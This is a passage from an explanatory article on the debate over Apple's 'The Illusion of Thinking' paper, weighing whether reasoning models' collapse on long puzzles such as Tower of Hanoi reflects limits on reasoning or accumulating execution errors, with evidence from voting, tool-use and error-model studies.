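The team tested only one model in the replication, and ten failures in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%. Still, the result makes the token limit an unlikely explanation for the collapse at eight disks. Gemini could write out 197 correct river crossings, but it could not reliably complete the 255 moves of an eight-disk tower, even a few at a time. Splitting the task into stages doesn't reduce the total number of moves that have to be right, so the experiment can't show whether Gemini lacked the method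 or made mistakes carrying it out.

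## Does the collapse show that AI models cannot reason?

In June 2025, Gary Marcus took Apple's paper as a severe blow to language models. The paper's critics replied that its experiments measured how much a model could write without a mistake rather than how well it thinks. Opus and Lawsen wrote that the question was whether such tests could "distinguish reasoning from typing".

"The Illusion of Thinking" claims less than its title suggests. Shojaee and colleagues conclude that "current approaches may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning", meaning reasoning that still works when a problem grows or changes. They do not conclude that the models cannot reason at all, and they acknowledge that their puzzles are "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks". Their conclusion still assumes that a limit on reasoning caused the collapse, and there is a simpler explanation.

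### How small errors add up

Suppose a model picks the correct move 99% of the time, its errors are independent of one another, and it never repairs a mistake. Its chance of finishing a puzzle of n moves is then 0.99^n. For Tower of Hanoi, this gives the following success rates:

| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
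| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically zero | 1.7% |

A small, constant error rate per move can produce a sharp collapse in Tower of Hanoi. Each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the success rate. A 50% success rate falls to 25% with one more disk, 6% with two and 0.4% with three. Accuracy drops steeply as disks are added, even though the model is no worse at any single move.

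R1's results fit this account. Its 18.2% success rate with eight disks implies an error in about 0.7% of moves, which predicts 3% success with nine disks. At that success rate, the chance that all 25 attempts fail is more than 40%, so it is unsurprising that R1 solved none. Claude's results fit badly, because it solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time, which implies an error rate well below 1%. At such a rate it should also have solved the eight-disk puzzle most of the time, but its accuracy there was close to zero.

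In their revised paper, Apple's researchers responded to the argument with an experiment on temperature. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token and then draws one at random, and the temperature setting controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero, the model always takes the most probable token. The researchers ran R1 this way, and it did worse. It collapsed at eight disks instead of nine in Tower of Hanoi, and at four blocks in Blocks World, a size at which it had solved 44.1% of puzzles with random draws.

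So unlucky sampling is not the main cause, at least for R1. But errors can still compound at temperature zero, because the most probable token may be wrong, and a longer solution gives the model more chances to make a mistake. Repeated attempts at temperature zero are also nearly identical, so researchers learn little more from them than from a single attempt.

The early errors are evidence against the token limit as the cause of the collapse, but they do not rule out compounding errors. A model with a 1% chance of error on each move will, on average, make its first error at about move 100 of any long puzzle, which is about where the first error occurred with ten disks.

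If the error rate per move were constant, though, the first error should come at about the same move with 12 disks as with ten. Claude sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks, but got past move 100 with ten. With eight disks, the first error came around move 40 or 50 (the paper gives both figures). These differences are evidence against a constant rate, although each is based on only 25 attempts.

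Apple's best evidence against the compounding-error explanation comes from the short puzzles. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time should solve the 11-move River Crossing puzzle in 90% of attempts and the 24-move Checker Jumping puzzle in 79%. The models mostly failed at both. In River Crossing they typically went wrong by about move 4, which would mean an error in roughly every fourth move, too many to be just slips in following a good plan.

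Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that a constant, independent error rate fitted their data poorly. They instead attribute errors to attention, the mechanism by which a model picks out the earlier tokens that matter for the next one. In their account, small inaccuracies in attention accumulate over a long task, and the model makes a visible error once they pass a threshold.

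Their formula has two adjustable quantities, a noise level r and the number of directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong. With two such directions, accuracy on a task of length c is 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)). If r is 0.0001, a value chosen here for illustration, accuracy is almost perfect at 31 steps, 46% at 127, 14% at 255 and 4% at 511. These figures are much closer to the pattern Apple found in Tower of Hanoi than those from a constant error rate.

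Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts. It fitted most of the tasks well but failed completely on one. They offer the formula as an alternative to the idea that reasoning collapses.

### Knowing the method and carrying it out

Solving a puzzle takes planning (finding a method that works) and execution (carrying out every step without error). Apple's researchers tried to separate the two by adding the standard algorithm for Tower of Hanoi to the prompt, but the models still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. Critics objected that the models had probably memorised this algorithm already, so adding it to the prompt gave them no new information. The researchers then repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping and got the same result.

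The Checker Jumping experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. The algorithm in the prompt was a backtracking search, which tries each legal move in turn and goes back when stuck. It doesn't identify the right move in advance, so the models still had to find the solution, and working through the search can take far more steps than the solution itself.

The Tower of Hanoi result is more solid, but researchers disagree about what it means. Shojaee and colleagues take it to show that the models are weak at following logical steps, which they count as part of reasoning. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues instead that the models had the right plan, since they followed it correctly for many moves, but made mistakes carrying it out.

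Opus and Lawsen provided some evidence for this view. They asked four models to write a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. They reported "very high accuracy", with answers of under 5,000 tokens, but ran only a few trials and gave no exact figures. Apple had tested only one of the four models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Programs for Tower of Hanoi are common in textbooks, so the models may simply have recalled one. The test suggests that Claude knew a correct method for a puzzle it could not complete by hand, but it does not show whether Claude could have worked out that method itself.

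### The dispute over tools

Apple's researchers did not let the models run programs, and they defend this by comparing it to a maths exam. A student might complain about having to integrate by hand when software gives the answer instantly, but the teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands. The researchers also ask how anyone could expect a model that cannot reliably carry out a sequence of steps to write complex code.

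The exam comparison is a fair defence of what they chose to measure, but their doubt about code has held up less well. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) tested newer models on a task that no model could have memorised. The model has to find the next term in a random logical formula with many terms, given the terms found so far and 32 rows of ones and zeros. It must work out what the known terms contribute to each row, cancel that contribution, and then identify the three variables in the missing term. More known terms make the calculation longer but require no new idea. A guess has a 1 in 220 chance of being right.

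| Known terms | Opus 4.8 alone | Opus 4.8 with code | Sol 5.6 alone | Sol 5.6 with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 |
| 255 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 |

Four more of Sol's requests at 255 terms ended in server errors. Even if they count as failures, its score with code is 88%.

The researchers also tested whether writing a program helps by itself, perhaps by making a model organise its reasoning. They let two small Qwen3 models from Alibaba solve one step with code, then left the working program in the conversation, switched off the ability to run it and asked for the next step. Both models fell to about the level of guessing, even with three chances to revise their answers, so the gain came from running the code.

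A model can therefore fail at almost every long calculation by hand and still write a program that does it correctly. This undercuts Apple's inference from poor execution to poor coding. But the results without tools support Apple's original observation: Opus 4.8 and Sol 5.6 are much stronger than the models of early 2025, and their accuracy still collapsed on this task.

### Long tasks, one step at a time

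Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99, and then named one word per turn. The model had to look up the number and add it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B without thinking, kept the total correct through turn 15 in fewer than half of its runs.

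Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. Models made more errors when more of their earlier answers were wrong. Very large models did well in long conversations if their earlier answers were all correct, but they too did worse when some were wrong. This may be because models are trained to continue text in the most likely way, which could lead them to continue a pattern of errors.

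Qwen3 models with thinking on did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The finding therefore doesn't directly explain Apple's results, which also came from reasoning models. But the models Apple tested wrote their moves in one long answer, while the Qwen3 models started their reasoning afresh on each turn.

The researchers then measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it made about one error per 10,000 steps. Addition is more forgiving than Tower of Hanoi, because a model can add the numbers in any order, while every move in the puzzle depends on the one before.

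Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took the opposite approach and made each task as short as possible. Their system solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without error. It calls a language model separately for each move and provides only the information needed for that move. It requests several answers and accepts one once that answer leads every other by a set number of votes. It also discards responses with warning signs such as bad formatting, which often accompany faulty reasoning.

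Voting works well when errors are random. Suppose a model is right 99% of the time and always makes the same mistake when it is wrong. If the winner needs a lead of three votes, the wrong answer wins about once in a million moves. With a lead of four, it wins about once in 100 million, and the model solves the 20-disk puzzle about 99% of the time. Meyerson and colleagues found that fairly small models without thinking were good enough.

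Their result shows that language models can easily make individual moves but have difficulty making a long sequence of them. It does not show that a model can do this unaided, because the system around it divides up the work, passes each new position to the next model call and counts the votes.

Voting also stops working when a model consistently makes the same mistake. In *LEAD* (2026), Denys Pushkin and Emmanuel Abbé, who work at Apple and the Swiss university EPFL, found this with Checker Jumping. Unlike the earlier Apple team, they gave the models a strategy for choosing each move. They asked for one move at a time, together with the new position. The models did well on most steps, but on a few "hard steps" a model was wrong more than half the time, so adding votes made the wrong answer more likely to win.

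The models' usual mistake was copying the board wrongly. OpenAI's o4-mini mostly chose the right move but then miscopied the board, for example by leaving out one checker from a long row of the same colour. It made few such errors in Tower of Hanoi, where every disk has its own number.

Pushkin and Abbé's remedy was to have the model look ahead when its first answers disagree. The model predicts the next eight moves from both the current position and the one before, and the method takes a vote among these predictions. With 17 checkers of each colour, a puzzle that takes 323 moves, GPT-5.2 succeeded in 80% of runs with this method and in none with plain step-by-step voting. Looking ahead used about 43.5 million tokens per solution, compared with 2.1 million for plain voting.

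With plain voting, GPT-5.2's success rate was 20%, 100%, 0%, 96% and 0% on puzzles with 13, 14, 15, 16 and 17 checkers of each colour. A few hard steps that occur only at some sizes explain this pattern much better than a constant error rate or a general limit on complexity, neither of which predicts that a model will fail at 15 and succeed at 16.

### Collapse in newer models

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, April 2026) reaches a conclusion closer to Apple's. The study gave six models nine kinds of puzzle, including Tower of Hanoi, Sudoku and Rubik's Cube, at five or six levels of difficulty. Average success fell most sharply between the third and fourth levels. On the fourth level of Tower of Hanoi, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded. GPT-5 Pro did best overall, with about 80% of its answers correct.

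The study is hard to rely on for more than this broad pattern. It shows its results in charts without tables of scores, and it omits the number of runs and the puzzle sizes behind each level. Without the sizes, readers cannot check whether every River Crossing puzzle had a solution. Four of the six models failed even the easiest Sudoku, but the required answer format, a string of 81 characters, may have contributed as much as poor reasoning.

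The program that checks Checker Jumping solutions also lets a checker jump over one of its own colour, which the stated rules don't allow. This could only have made the models look better, so it doesn't explain their failures.

Utsho and colleagues' interpretation of the collapse has a more serious problem. They assume that a model that really reasons would get worse gradually, and that an abrupt fall is a sign of pattern matching. But they also note that the formula they give for compounding errors leads to a sharp collapse, so we can't use an abrupt fall to distinguish reasoning from pattern matching.

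### What AI results in mathematics change

Mathematics also provides evidence on Apple's wider claim. Koplow and colleagues point to the solution that OpenAI reported in September 2026 to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. They see such results as a sign that reasoning models have some ability to solve problems unlike those in their training data.

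Results of this kind are hard to reconcile with "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning", because a model cannot recall a solution that nobody had found. But Apple's researchers were writing about the approaches of 2025, and models have improved a great deal since.

New mathematical results are much weaker evidence that a model can carry out a long procedure without errors or tools. An author can find and repair a faulty step in a proof before publishing it, whereas a single illegal move ended an attempt at Apple's puzzles. None of the puzzle studies described here tested the strongest models of late 2026, so they don't show how many Tower of Hanoi disks those models could move without tools.
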